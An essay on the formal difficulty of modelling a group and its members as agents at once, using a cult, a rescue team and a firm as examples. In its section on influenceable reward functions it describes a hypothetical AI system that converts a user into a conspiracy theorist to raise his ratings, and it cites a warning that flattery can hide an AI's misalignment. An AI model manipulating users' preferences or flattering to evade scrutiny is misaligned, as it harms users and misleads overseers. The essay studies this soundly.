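# Modelling a group and its members as agents at the same time: the formal difficulties

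## Treating a group and its members as agents at the same time

A group agent is a group, such as a firm, a court or a country, that people can usefully describe as having its own beliefs and goals. People can usefully describe its members in the same way. Newspapers report that one country wants something that clashes with another's interests, or that a company is pursuing a new strategy, and readers accept this even though they know that the company consists of people with their own goals. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, regard such statements as mostly approximations, but ones that help people understand and predict the world. The difficulty lies in writing a mathematical model in which the description of the group is consistent with the descriptions of its members. Decision theorists have a well-developed account of one agent facing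 the world, and game theorists have one of several agents facing each other, but how an agent relates to the agents inside it is much less settled.

### Predicting by beliefs and goals

The notion of agent used here comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict the next move of a chess-playing computer. In the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics to trace the electrical energy through the circuits until the machine prints a move. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables for anyone to do it in practice. In the design stance, one ignores what the components are made of and follows the program's instructions, assuming that nothing breaks. In the intentional stance, one predicts what a system will do by ascribing to it beliefs, goals and the rationality to act on them. The computer's opponent usually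 takes this third stance. She works out the best move, given the position and the aim of checkmate, and expects the computer to make it.

A person can switch between stances without contradicting herself. She may take the intentional stance while playing against the computer, the design stance while rewriting its program and the physical stance while repairing it.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) explains how to take the intentional stance toward a system. The observer treats the system as rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. For example, if a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict which way it will go without knowing anything about its nervous system. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and weakens that assumption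 when the system turns out to be forgetful or confused.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, suggests a way to judge whether one such ascription is better than another. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the data. His example is a picture of 900 dots, printed in ten rows of ninety, with ten black dots followed by ten white ones and so on. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the printer made only a few mistakes, a much shorter message can state the rule and list the exceptions. As the mistakes increase, the list grows until using the rule no longer shortens the message.

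Describing people by their beliefs and desires easily passes this test. It takes a moment to predict that someone will duck when a brick flies at her, whereas it would be hopeless to predict this by tracing the light from the brick to her eye and the signals from her eye to her muscles. Predictions from beliefs and desires are sometimes wrong, and Dennett allows a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. One observer may prefer a very simple pattern with many exceptions and another a more complicated pattern with few, and both may do well if they bet on their predictions. In chess, the intentional stance often leaves half a dozen plausible moves, which is still far fewer than the number of legal ones.

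Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems made of humans and AIs, uses the same test as a working definition. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan, he described agents as systems that can be described briefly and efficiently in terms of beliefs and goals. For example, "the cat is chasing the mouse" compresses an enormous physical description into a few words. On this view, agency comes in degrees. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett written for AI safety researchers, recommends asking how much sense it makes to consider a system an agent, rather than whether it really is one.

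### A firm and the people in it

An analyst treats a supermarket chain as an agent that wants to keep its market share and believes that a rival is about to open a shop across the road. She predicts that the chain will cut its prices. Her prediction would stand even if most of the staff were replaced. She then models the manager who sets the prices. He wants a promotion and believes that his superiors punish risk before the quarterly review, so she predicts that he will delay any cut until after the review.

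Each prediction is reasonable on its own. But the chain's price cut consists of things the manager and his colleagues do, so the chain cannot cut its prices this week if he and everyone else with the authority to do it waits. Treating the chain and its members as agents at the same time therefore requires some account of how the beliefs and goals ascribed to the chain fit with those ascribed to its members. The chess computer did not raise this problem because only one of the three stances towards it involved beliefs and goals, whereas in the supermarket case both the chain and its members are ascribed them.

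*An Operational Definition of Institutional Beliefs*, by Wang, Graf and Werner, offers a reason to treat a group as an agent even though its members do everything. It gives a two-part criterion for when a system counts as a believer. The system's behaviour must be reliably predictable from the intentional stance, and taking that stance must give the observer predictive power that she did not already have. The paper illustrates this with the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen's example of gunfire during a naval blockade. An observer who has read the Navy's published rules of engagement can predict that its ships will fire, under certain conditions, on anyone the Navy believes to have hostile intent. An observer who studies the commanders one at a time is likely to do worse, because she loses sight of the procedures that limit what each commander may decide.

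The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* records a common view that beliefs ascribed to bodies like the Federal Reserve are mere fictions. In *Interpreting Organizations*, Tollefsen argues instead that organisations are genuine agents, because they have a rational point of view from which they deliberate and bear responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) raises a more awkward objection, that being able to view a group as an agent hardly seems enough to make it one. When several people are pulling a car out of a ditch, an onlooker may well say that the group wants the car back on the road, but something about the group's internal structure has to justify the ascription.

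The first dispute matters less to a modeller than it might seem, because even if she thinks the chain's goals are a convenient fiction, she still needs them to be consistent with what she believes about the manager. The objection about structure is harder to set aside, since answering it requires explaining how the parts produce the whole.

### Utility, and how to read it off choices

To turn ascriptions into mathematics, decision theorists replace "wants" with a utility function. This is a function that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that act:

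EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the outcomes o. An expected-utility maximiser picks the act for which this figure is highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. If she leaves it at home, she either gets wet, which has utility 0, or stays dry with her hands free, which has utility 10. The expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If she takes it, she stays dry but encumbered whatever the weather, which has utility 5. She takes the umbrella because that option has the higher expected utility.

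The size of the numbers matters as well as their order. If being wet is worth 2, dry but encumbered 4, and dry with free hands 8, the outcomes are ranked as before. But leaving the umbrella now has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the advice changes to leaving it.

An observer can work backwards from behaviour to the numbers, which economists call revealed preference. The observer fixes the scale by giving 0 to getting wet and 10 to walking dry with free hands. If the walker takes her umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50 per cent and leaves it whenever the chance is lower, the two acts must be equally good to her at exactly 50 per cent. Walking dry with an umbrella is therefore worth as much to her as an even gamble between 0 and 10, which is 5. If she switched at 30 per cent instead, it would be worth 7. As Wang and colleagues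 explain, this approach goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who measured how much an agent wants something by the risk she will run to get it.

The inference assumed that the walker trusts the forecast. If she privately gives rain a higher probability than the forecasters do, the same choices imply a different utility. The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with beliefs and wishes together by proving that if an agent's choices obey certain axioms of consistency, an observer can model her as though she had a probability for each state of the world and a utility for each outcome, and always maximised expected utility. The observer doesn't need a view of what goes on in her head, so revealed preference suits the intentional stance well, and one can at least try applying it to a firm.

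Two features of utility functions matter for groups. First, they need not be selfish. A person may prefer giving money to charity over spending it on dinners, and an employee's utility function may put great weight on the success of her firm. Second, the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by three, or adding seven to each, changes none of her choices. So a utility of 10 for Alice can't be compared with a utility of 10 for Bob without a further assumption about how their scales relate, and adding members' utilities into a utility for the group requires such an assumption.

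### Goals that fit anything

It can also be too easy to ascribe beliefs and desires. Dennett's example in *True Believers* is the lectern in a lecture hall. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but the prediction is uninformative because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to match.

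The same trick works with utility functions. Suppose every outcome in the umbrella example has a utility of 3. Taking the umbrella and leaving it then both have expected utility 3, whatever the weather, so the walker maximises expected utility whatever she does. As Jørgensen and colleagues put it, modelling something as an agent with a constant utility function makes no false predictions, but no non-vacuous ones either. Researchers who try to infer a machine's goals from its behaviour have faced this problem from the start. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), no single experiment can establish that an agent's rewards are not constant.

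Banning constant functions would not be enough. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy, or rule for choosing actions in each situation, is optimal under some reward function. If the policy involves no chance, some reward function makes it the only optimal policy. So one can always construct a goal that fits the behaviour of the walker, the lectern or the Navy.

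One remedy, in the spirit of *Real Patterns*, is to penalise complexity. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a method by Orseau and colleagues that can give more weight to utility functions with shorter descriptions. The method uses each candidate function to predict how an almost optimal agent would behave, then applies Bayes' rule to find the probability that the system is an agent rather than a mere device. Suppose we watch a walker follow her 50 per cent rule on ten walks. A model with that rule and a slip one time in twenty gives her choices a probability of about 0.6 (0.95 to the tenth power). A constant utility function makes both options equally likely on every walk, so it gives her choices a probability of about 0.001. A function tailored to the ten choices fits as well as the rule does, but it starts with less weight because it needs a longer description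 to list them.

I think most modellers would agree that the danger is greater with groups than with lecterns, because group behaviour is easy to describe after the fact.

 

A goal ascribed to a group has to do more than redescribe what the members did, and it has to yield better predictions than modelling the members one by one. An observer could say that a crowd leaving a railway station wanted to take exactly the routes that people took, but this adds nothing to a list of the routes.

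### Up, down and sideways

Two relations connect a group to its members. In the upward relation, the members' attitudes and acts determine the group's. For example, when a committee of three votes on where to move an office, majority voting turns three preferences into one decision. Social choice theory, a large and mature subject, is the study of such aggregation rules.

The downward relation is how the group acts on its members. A group can change what its members do without changing their preferences. If a firm offers a bonus for Saturday work, an employee who values the money more than a morning in bed will come in, but her utility function stays the same. Over some years, training and company life may also change her preferences, so that she comes in on Saturdays without the bonus because she now cares about the work. An observer inferring her utility function from her choices would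 then get a different result than before, and the firm would be part of the explanation.

Game theory is hard to apply to a group and its members at the same time, because the members' acts settle what the group does. A game consists of a list of players, the acts open to each, and a utility function for each over the outcomes. This works well for two rival firms, or for two employees competing for the same promotion. Suppose, though, that a bakery has two bakers, and the bakery itself is entered as a third player. The bakery can open on Sunday or stay shut, and each baker can come in or stay home. The standard set-up for expected utility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, requires that no state of the world rule out any of the agent's acts. For the bakery, what the bakers do is part of the state of the world. If both stay home, the bakery cannot open, which violates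 the requirement.

One can avoid this by entering the bakery's owner as the player, which is often sensible, but the result is a game between three people in which the bakery is no longer an agent. The theory of coalitions doesn't solve this either. Jørgensen and colleagues note that it models how coalitions form without addressing whether a coalition is a single agent. An ordinary game also fixes the players' utilities from the start, so it cannot represent a group that changes what its members want. Kulveit claimed to Filan that nothing as good as game theory exists for this vertical direction, between a group and its members, at least if both are to be entities of the same type.

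The question is whether one formal description can treat a group and its members as agents at the same time. The beliefs and goals it ascribes at each level would have to be useful for prediction. It would also have to specify how the members' attitudes and acts make up those of the group, and how the group changes its members, including what they believe and want. Where the predictions at the two levels conflict, as they did for the supermarket and its manager, it should give a way to work out which to revise.

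## A cult whose members approve of it

Kulveit's main example of a system that existing mathematics handles badly is a cult. In his May 2024 interview with Filan, he set aside the leader and other particulars and said he thinks the problem with cults is that the group gains agency and the members lose it. He sometimes meets followers of a religion near an underground station, and finds it sensible to model them as slightly robotic people carrying out a strategy that benefits the group. Yet they more or less approve of what they are doing. If an observer writes down their utility functions, these closely match what the group wants, so the description doesn't show that the members have lost agency.

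The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which Kulveit founded in Prague, used the same example when it announced its plans in 2022. It said that a group that turns its followers into cultists modifies and exploits them, making them less like agents and the group more like one.

Kulveit thinks a group can gain without its members losing. In a well-functioning family, he told Filan, the family has some agency of its own and the members are also better able to get what they want. Filan added that many people want to be part of something larger, so a group can have too little agency as well as too much. A useful model would have to distinguish the cult from the family, even though the members of both say they are content.

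### The case in numbers

Suppose Ruth can spend each evening either with her family or recruiting for the cult. Before she joins, she values a family evening at 10 and a recruiting evening at 2. The cult, treated as an agent, values them at 2 and 10. A year after she joins, Ruth's values match the cult's.

| | Evening with family | Evening recruiting |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth before joining | 10 | 2 |
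| The cult | 2 | 10 |
| Ruth after joining | 2 | 10 |

One way to measure harm is to subtract the utility an agent got from the highest utility she could have had. If someone had forced Ruth to recruit before she joined, this shortfall would have been 10 − 2 = 8. After joining, she recruits willingly and gets 10, the most she could have, so her shortfall is zero. The cult's shortfall is zero too. Changing the units of either utility scale leaves both shortfalls at zero, because Ruth and the cult each still get their best available outcome.

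Suppose a second member, Daniel, has gone through the same change. The cult's utility is the sum of its values for the two members' evenings, and Ruth and Daniel have both adopted that sum as their own utility function. The cult and each member get 20 if both recruit, 12 if only one does, and 4 if neither does. Game theorists call this a game of identical interests, because each outcome has the same utility for every player. Both members recruit, and neither could do better by doing anything else.

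The same payoffs also describe a mountain rescue team. Two volunteers want a lost walker found, and each can search or stay at the base. Searching corresponds to recruiting, and staying at the base to the family evening. A rescue team is close to an ideal group, yet any measure of harm that uses only the payoffs must give it and the cult the same score. The two differ in how their members came to share the group's goals, which a game leaves out.

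Kulveit's remark about robotic people suggests looking at prediction instead. Perhaps a member has lost agency when an observer who knows the group's goals can't predict her behaviour any better by learning her own goals. This is true of Ruth, whose evenings can be predicted from the cult's goals, but it is also true of a volunteer during a search.

### What Kulveit asks of a formalism

In November 2024, Kulveit posted *Hierarchical Agency*, a conversation with the language model Claude in which he gave three requirements for the formalism he thinks is missing.

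The first is that objects at different levels must be of the same type. The kind of mathematical object that represents Ruth should also represent the cult, which could then be a member of something larger. His counterexample was a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract, which is not an agent. He also wants the formalism to be expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels and groups that gain agency at their members' expense. It should allow different beliefs at different levels, and goals that concern other levels, such as a firm's goal of having more loyal employees. Finally, the objects must represent intentionality, meaning that they have something like beliefs and goals.

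Social choice theory falls short on the first two counts. Kulveit told Filan that it describes the upward relation reasonably well, but that its results are typically not agents and that it has no easy way to express how a group acts on its members. The cult illustrates the second problem. If Ruth and Daniel vote on how to spend their evenings, both vote for recruiting, and any reasonable aggregation rule will select the option they both prefer. But the rule starts from their preferences at the time of the vote, which the cult has already changed.

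Filan asked about Cartesian frames, a framework that Scott Garrabrant and others developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) represents an agent in its environment as a triple:

C = (A, E, ·)

Here A is the set of choices open to the agent, E is the set of ways the environment could be, and a · e is the world that results from choice a in environment e. The framework includes operations for deriving one agent from another. Committing restricts the agent to a subset B of its choices without changing their results. For example, if Ruth swears to recruit every evening, her choices shrink from two to one. Externalising moves part of an agent's choice into its environment. If we start with a frame for the cult, whose choices are pairs of acts by Ruth and Daniel, and externalise Daniel's act, we get a frame for Ruth in which Daniel is part of the environment.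 Ruth and the cult are then objects of the same type, unlike in social choice theory.

But a frame contains no goals. Ruth has the same two choices before and after her conversion, and they lead to the same worlds, so one frame represents her at both times. Kulveit makes a similar complaint, that frames suit actions better than beliefs or goals. They cannot express that a cult wants its members to be more cultish. He told Filan that he had hoped someone would extend the framework to do this, but that it didn't seem to have happened. Adding a utility function to each frame would supply goals, though Ruth's would again equal the cult's. Kulveit prefers models of markets and traders, which include influence in both directions but allow too few kinds of it. He is most hopeful about mathematics based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience.

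### Going back to earlier preferences

An obvious fix is to judge Ruth's evenings by the utility function she had before she joined. Recruiting then gives her 2 when she could have had 10, so the shortfall of 8 reappears.

But education can have the same structure. A student starts medical school valuing an evening with friends at 10 and an evening on the wards at 2. Six years later she loves medicine, and her values have reversed to match the hospital's. Her earlier utility function also gives a shortfall of 8, but few people would say the school harmed her. The rule can even favour the cult. A child who grew up in it has no earlier preferences. And if Ruth leaves after ten years and comes to love her family again, the preferences she had before leaving are the ones the cult gave her.

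One might instead discount preferences that people formed in the wrong way. In 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Since the fox no longer wants the grapes, keeping them from him leaves him no worse off by his present preferences. Elster asked why social choice should rest on satisfying people's wants if those wants have adjusted to what people could get. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences.

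LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster had a narrow process in mind, in which the fox reacts unconsciously to the discomfort of wanting what he cannot have. Elster distinguished this from character planning, in which someone deliberately tries to change her own desires, as a Stoic might.

Ruth fits this account only in part. If the cult forbade visits home and the value she placed on them then fell from 10 to 2, she would resemble the fox. But the value she placed on recruiting also rose from 2 to 10, and a lack of options doesn't explain that. A novice who enters a strict religious order because she wants to stop caring about worldly things has planned her change, so Elster's objection doesn't apply to her. Yet she and Ruth could end up with the same utility function and make the same choices. To tell them apart, a modeller needs to know how each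 came to want what she wants.

The modeller must also decide what to use in place of a discounted preference. Restoring the earlier preference brings back the medical student's problem. Leaving the discounted preference out without replacing it makes the model worse at predicting Ruth, which was its original purpose, because she acts on the preferences she now has.

### Measuring what members could do

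Kulveit described the members of a good family as empowered, and raised the question of how to measure this formally. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had already proposed an information-theoretic measure called empowerment in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next, regardless of what she wants. This looks promising for the cult case, because changing Ruth's preferences can't directly raise her score.

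Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions A to what she senses at a later time, S:

Empowerment = max I(A; S)

I(A; S) is the mutual information between the action A and the later state S, or the average number of bits an observer learns about the state from knowing the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to pick her actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results.

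Suppose Ruth can do four things on a given evening: recruit, pray, visit her family or leave the cult for good. Her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the cult locks the gates so that she can only recruit or pray, her empowerment falls to 1 bit. Empowerment therefore distinguishes a cult that keeps its members by force. But if the gates are open and Ruth no longer wants to go through them, her empowerment is still 2 bits.

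This follows from the definition. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that empowerment concerns an agent's potential actions, which she may never take. To reach the maximum in this example, Ruth would have to pick one of the four options at random each evening, but the calculation does not predict what she will actually do.

Measuring the information in Ruth's actual behaviour would not help. She recruits every evening without fail, so her acts carry 0 bits, but so do those of a mother who goes home every evening without fail. Another option is to restrict the measure to the parts of the world an agent seeks to control, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does. This gives 1 bit both before Ruth joins, when she wants to control whether she is with her family, and after, when she wants to control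 whether she recruits.

A measure that leaves out goals can also give a high score to someone who can't reach any of hers, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves. In one of its examples, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One robot blocks all four goals but lets her flip any of seven switches that have nothing to do with them. Another freezes the switches and lets her reach whichever goal she has. Her empowerment is 9 bits with the first robot and about 3.7 with the second. By the same reasoning, a cult could give its members many small choices about prayers and meals, stop them from seeing their families, and still score well on empowerment.

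Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure by Heitzig and Potham that does include goals. For each goal g on a list, it takes the probability C(g) that the person would reach g if she were pursuing it. In the simplest version, her power is the logarithm of the sum:

Power = log₂ Σ C(g)

Let Ruth's goals be recruiting, seeing her family and leaving the cult. If she would succeed at each, her power is log₂ 3, or about 1.58. Suppose that after ten years she has no savings and her family barely speaks to her, so her chance of success is now 0.5 if she tries to see them and 0.3 if she tries to leave. Her power has fallen to log₂ (1 + 0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.85. This measure improves on empowerment, which would require only that the gates were open. However, each probability is Ruth's chance of success if she pursued the goal, so her power is still 1.58 if her savings and family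 ties are intact and only her wishes have changed. The result also depends on who writes the list of goals, since the cult's list might differ from her parents'.

Goal revelation, which the paper introduces, measures how much an observer can learn from a person's behaviour about which goal she is pursuing. It would be zero for a member who obeyed regardless of what she privately wanted. Ruth is different, because she would go home if she wanted to. Goal revelation can be high even when people never get what they want. In one of the paper's examples, someone rewires a system so that pursuing either of two goals produces the other. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits while the chance of success falls from 90 per cent to zero.

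A defender of these measures could say that they get Ruth right. She could leave, she would succeed if she tried, and she prefers to stay, so perhaps she has lost nothing. Kulveit's example depends on the premise that people can lose agency while keeping all their options. He supports this premise by appealing to intuition, and someone who doesn't share that intuition will not see a gap in the mathematics here.

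### When one party can change another's preferences

AI researchers have met a closely related problem, because an AI assistant can change what its user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making. The standard version has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving between states, and one reward function that the system tries to maximise. The extended version adds the person's cognitive state, which the system's actions can change, and has a separate reward function for each cognitive state.

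Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but at +100 once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them has a total of −100 after the first step, zero after the second and +100 after the third, so it will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

We can put the cult in the system's place. Suppose Ruth's first evening of recruiting converts her, and we compare ten evenings of recruiting with ten evenings at home. The totals depend on whether we use Ruth's ratings from before or after her conversion.

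| Who rates the evenings | Ten evenings recruiting | Ten evenings at home |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth as she was at the start | 20 | 100 |
| Ruth as she is on each evening | 92 | 100 |
| Ruth as she is at the end | 100 | 100 |

The 92 is the sum of one evening rated 2 and nine rated 10. If conversion led Ruth to rate recruiting at 12 instead, the second row would become 110 against 100 and the third 120 against 100. Converting her would then look like a benefit, but comparing her 12 after conversion with her 10 before it requires the same kind of assumption as comparing Alice's utilities with Bob's.

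Carroll and colleagues examine eight rules for choosing whose ratings count and find problems with all of them. One rule uses a person's initial ratings, which can keep people as they started. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him back if he ever recovers. Another uses the preferences a person would have developed without the system, which excludes any improvement that only the system could bring about. The most cautious rule allows a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Ruth's original self rates ten evenings of recruiting at 20 and ten evenings at home at 100, so this rule forbids the cult to convert her. It also forbids the school to train the medical student, whose ratings are the same.

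The paper also notes that one can make the influence seem desirable by changing the story about Bob without changing the mathematics. It concludes that the formal structure may sometimes be insufficient to identify the right rule. The cult and the rescue team raised the same difficulty in a model that left out how the members' goals had changed. The difficulty remains in this model, which includes such a change, so adding a history of preferences is not enough to resolve it.

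Carroll and colleagues suggest that reward functions could also rate changes from one reward function to another. This might help distinguish the medical student, who wanted to become someone who loves medicine, from Ruth, who may never have wanted to become a recruiter. But the converted Ruth will probably rate her conversion highly, so the modeller again has to decide whether to use her ratings from before or after it.

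The framework has a more basic limitation for modelling groups. The AI system and Bob are separate, but the cult consists of Ruth, Daniel and the other members, and it converts people only through its members' actions. The framework can represent how the cult changes its members, but not how the members make up the cult and produce its actions. Carroll and colleagues propose adapting the framework to collectives by having the changing reward function represent the aggregated preferences of a whole society. That would describe a group whose goals change over time, but its members would no longer appear as agents.

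Kanwal and Tran (2026) extend this work in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that we can't tell from whether people's preferences are satisfied whether a system is respecting their agency or shaping what they want, and that designers should govern the influence itself. For example, a person's values should change only in ways she endorses on reflection, and the system's influence should stay within limits relative to some baseline. They also divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values.

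A layered model could help while a conversion is incomplete. If Ruth thinks of herself as a recruiter but still longs to be at home on Sunday evenings, the model can represent the conflict between her identity and her immediate wants. If the cult eventually changes every layer, the conflict disappears. A limit on influence is not a complete answer either, since Kanwal and Tran accept that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences deliberately and often for good reasons. Reflective endorsement is hard to check because a cult that praises its members might get their endorsement without deserving it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which discusses both papers, similarly warns that flattery can help a misaligned AI system hide its misalignment.

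### Rational members of strict groups

Economists have a different explanation for why people approve of groups that demand a lot from them. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, models a religion as a club whose members benefit from each other's participation. A service is better when others sing with enthusiasm and help each other afterwards. Such a club attracts free riders, who enjoy these benefits but contribute little. Commitment is hard to observe, but the club can see whether someone wears strange clothes or refuses to drink. Rules that require such behaviour produce nothing directly, but they drive the free riders away.

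Suppose half of a congregation gives ten hours a week and the other half gives two, and each member's benefit equals the average hours given, 6. The casual half could get 5 elsewhere, so they stay. The congregation then introduces a strange dress code. It reduces the benefit by 3 for each committed member and by 6 for each casual member, who spends more time among outsiders. A casual member could now get at most 10 − 6 = 4 by staying, so the casual half leaves. The average rises to ten hours, and each committed member gets 10 − 3 = 7, up from 6.

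The committed members sincerely approve of the dress code, although wearing the clothes is purely a burden to them. No one's utility function has changed, and the explanation doesn't ascribe beliefs or goals to the congregation. So members' approval of a group's harsh demands is poor evidence that the group has captured them, or even that treating it as an agent is useful.

In the model, a member's behaviour can also change without any change in her preferences. Suppose Ruth's family stare at her clothes and argue with her about the cult, so that an evening at home is now worth 1 to her. She goes recruiting, which she still values at 2. An observer who infers her utilities from her choices might conclude that she has stopped caring about her family, when the evenings at home have become worse.

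Iannaccone and several colleagues later tested the idea in a laboratory. In an article for Oxford University Press (2013), they wrote that other explanations are hard to rule out in real sects. Critics point to indoctrination, coercion or irrationality, other observers to unusual tastes, and members to tradition and hidden truths. They therefore used a game with no ideology, in which players divided money between themselves and a common fund and could join groups where keeping money paid less. Free riders tended to avoid these groups, and the players who joined had more reason to contribute.

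The result supports Iannaccone's mechanism, but it doesn't show that real cults leave their members' preferences unchanged. His model explains why people who were already committed when they arrived approve of the cult, whereas Ruth wanted to be at home. To tell which account fits a real member, we would need to know what she wanted before joining and what she would do if the clothes and the arguments were gone.

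### Whether one formalism is necessary

A commenter on Kulveit's post questioned the whole project, arguing that economists, political scientists and psychologists use mathematics for parts of the systems they study and combine several tools to understand the whole. The commenter suggested that AI safety researchers might expect too much from formal methods because of the culture of their field. Another commenter warned against a theory in which groups and members follow the same rules, because in physics symmetries can break down completely between small and large scales.

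The cult example partly supports this objection. An economist can explain the dress code with Iannaccone's model, a psychologist can study how recruits' desires change, and a sociologist can forecast how quickly the cult will grow. None of them needs to represent Ruth and the cult with the same kind of object.

Kulveit replied that his problem differs from typical research questions in psychology. He wants to specify how values should be allowed to evolve, and thinks a mathematical specification would hold up better as AI systems become more intelligent. He compared two ways to train a language model. One is to minimise a precisely defined statistical distance between two probability distributions. The other is to tell the model in words to make what it reads less surprising. He argued that a model's understanding of words like "surprising" is probably not very stable, so a lot of training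 on the verbal instruction would probably give pathological results.

The same commenter had suggested that what matters is whether the agents at the top of the hierarchy have the right goals. Kulveit answered that a group isn't necessarily more powerful than its members, and gave a university's tea appreciation society as an example.

His comparison is a good argument for precision, at least for someone who has to write down which kinds of influence are acceptable. It is a weaker argument for a single formalism, because the economist, the psychologist and the sociologist could each have a precise model. The better argument for connecting the levels is that these models depend on each other. The sociologist's forecast depends on how many members want to recruit. What members want depends on how much effort the cult puts into changing them, and a growing cult has more people to do this. Someone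 therefore has to pass results back and forth between the models and decide which one to correct when they disagree. A general method for this would give Kulveit much of what he wants, even if it represented Ruth and the cult as different kinds of object.

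## A firm that wants its employees to be more loyal

Most firms try to win their employees' loyalty by much milder means than a cult uses. Kulveit gave Filan the example "The corporation wants its employees to be more loyal." In his later post, Kulveit called this an instrumental goal, meaning that the firm wants loyalty for the sake of something else, such as profit. To express the example with utility functions, a modeller needs to specify the firm's utility function, what loyalty changes in an employee, and which acts are open to the firm, which is where the difficulties begin.

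### The firm as a third player

Suppose we model a firm as a player alongside its two employees, as with the bakery. The employees, Mira and Tom, can each work hard or take it easy. When one of them works hard, the effort lowers that employee's payoff by 3, but the team bonus rises by 2 for each employee and the firm earns 10 more after bonuses.

In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) requires a payoff for each player at every combination of the players' strategies. Mira and Tom have two strategies each. The firm acts only through them, so each of its strategies is a pair of theirs, and it has four. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (2026), a paper on the logic of what groups can bring about, likewise defines a coalition's joint action as an assignment of one action to each member. The game therefore has 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations.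 The table gives the payoffs to Mira, Tom and the firm, in that order.

| What Mira and Tom do | Firm: both hard | Firm: only Mira hard | Firm: only Tom hard | Firm: both easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work hard | 1, 1, 20 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| Only Mira works hard | impossible | −1, 2, 10 | impossible | impossible |
| Only Tom works hard | impossible | impossible | 2, −1, 10 | impossible |
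| Both take it easy | impossible | impossible | impossible | 0, 0, 0 |

Nash's definition of a game requires a payoff for all sixteen combinations, including the twelve that cannot occur. His definition of equilibrium also requires these payoffs, because a combination is an equilibrium when each player's strategy is best for that player "if the strategies of the others are held fixed". If we leave the firm out, Mira and Tom both take it easy, since each gains 1 by doing so whatever the other does. The firm would prefer both to work hard. To check whether it could do better, we would have to ask what it would get by switching to "both hard" while Mira and Tom go on taking it easy, which is impossible.

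One could fill the impossible cells with a terrible payoff, say −1,000 for everyone. But all four possible combinations are then equilibria, because any player who changes strategy alone lands in an impossible cell, so the model fits anything Mira and Tom might do. If the payoffs instead depend only on what Mira and Tom do, the firm's choice makes no difference, and the prediction is the same as it was without the firm. If only the firm's column counts, the model predicts that both will work hard, but Mira's and Tom's wishes become irrelevant.

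Causal models have a similar problem, because they assume that one can change one part of a system while leaving the others alone. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of two agents, one who wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and one who wants as few as possible. If a modeller draws their utilities as two separate variables, the link between them is logical rather than causal, which breaks the assumption. The firm's act and its employees' acts are linked in the same way. Mira and Tom don't cause the firm to work hard, because the firm's working hard consists of their working hard.

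### Letting "the firm" mean its owner

Economists usually take "the firm" to mean its owner, as one could with the bakery. If she can see who works hard, she can offer each employee an extra 1.5 for doing so. If Tom works hard, Mira then gets 2.5 by working hard and 2 by taking it easy. If he doesn't, she gets 0.5 by working hard and 0 by taking it easy. Both therefore work hard, and the owner keeps 20 − 3 = 17. Every combination of choices in this game is possible.

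An owner who can't see everything her employees do has the problem that principal-agent theory studies. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) define an agency relationship as a contract in which one or more people, the principals, engage another, the agent, to act for them with some authority to make decisions. "Agent" here means someone who acts for another, which is narrower than the sense used so far. If both sides maximise their own utility, the agent will sometimes act against the principal's interests. The principal can pay to monitor the agent, and the agent can pay for guarantees of good conduct, but some loss usually remains. Jensen and Meckling call the sum of these expenses and the remaining loss "agency costs".

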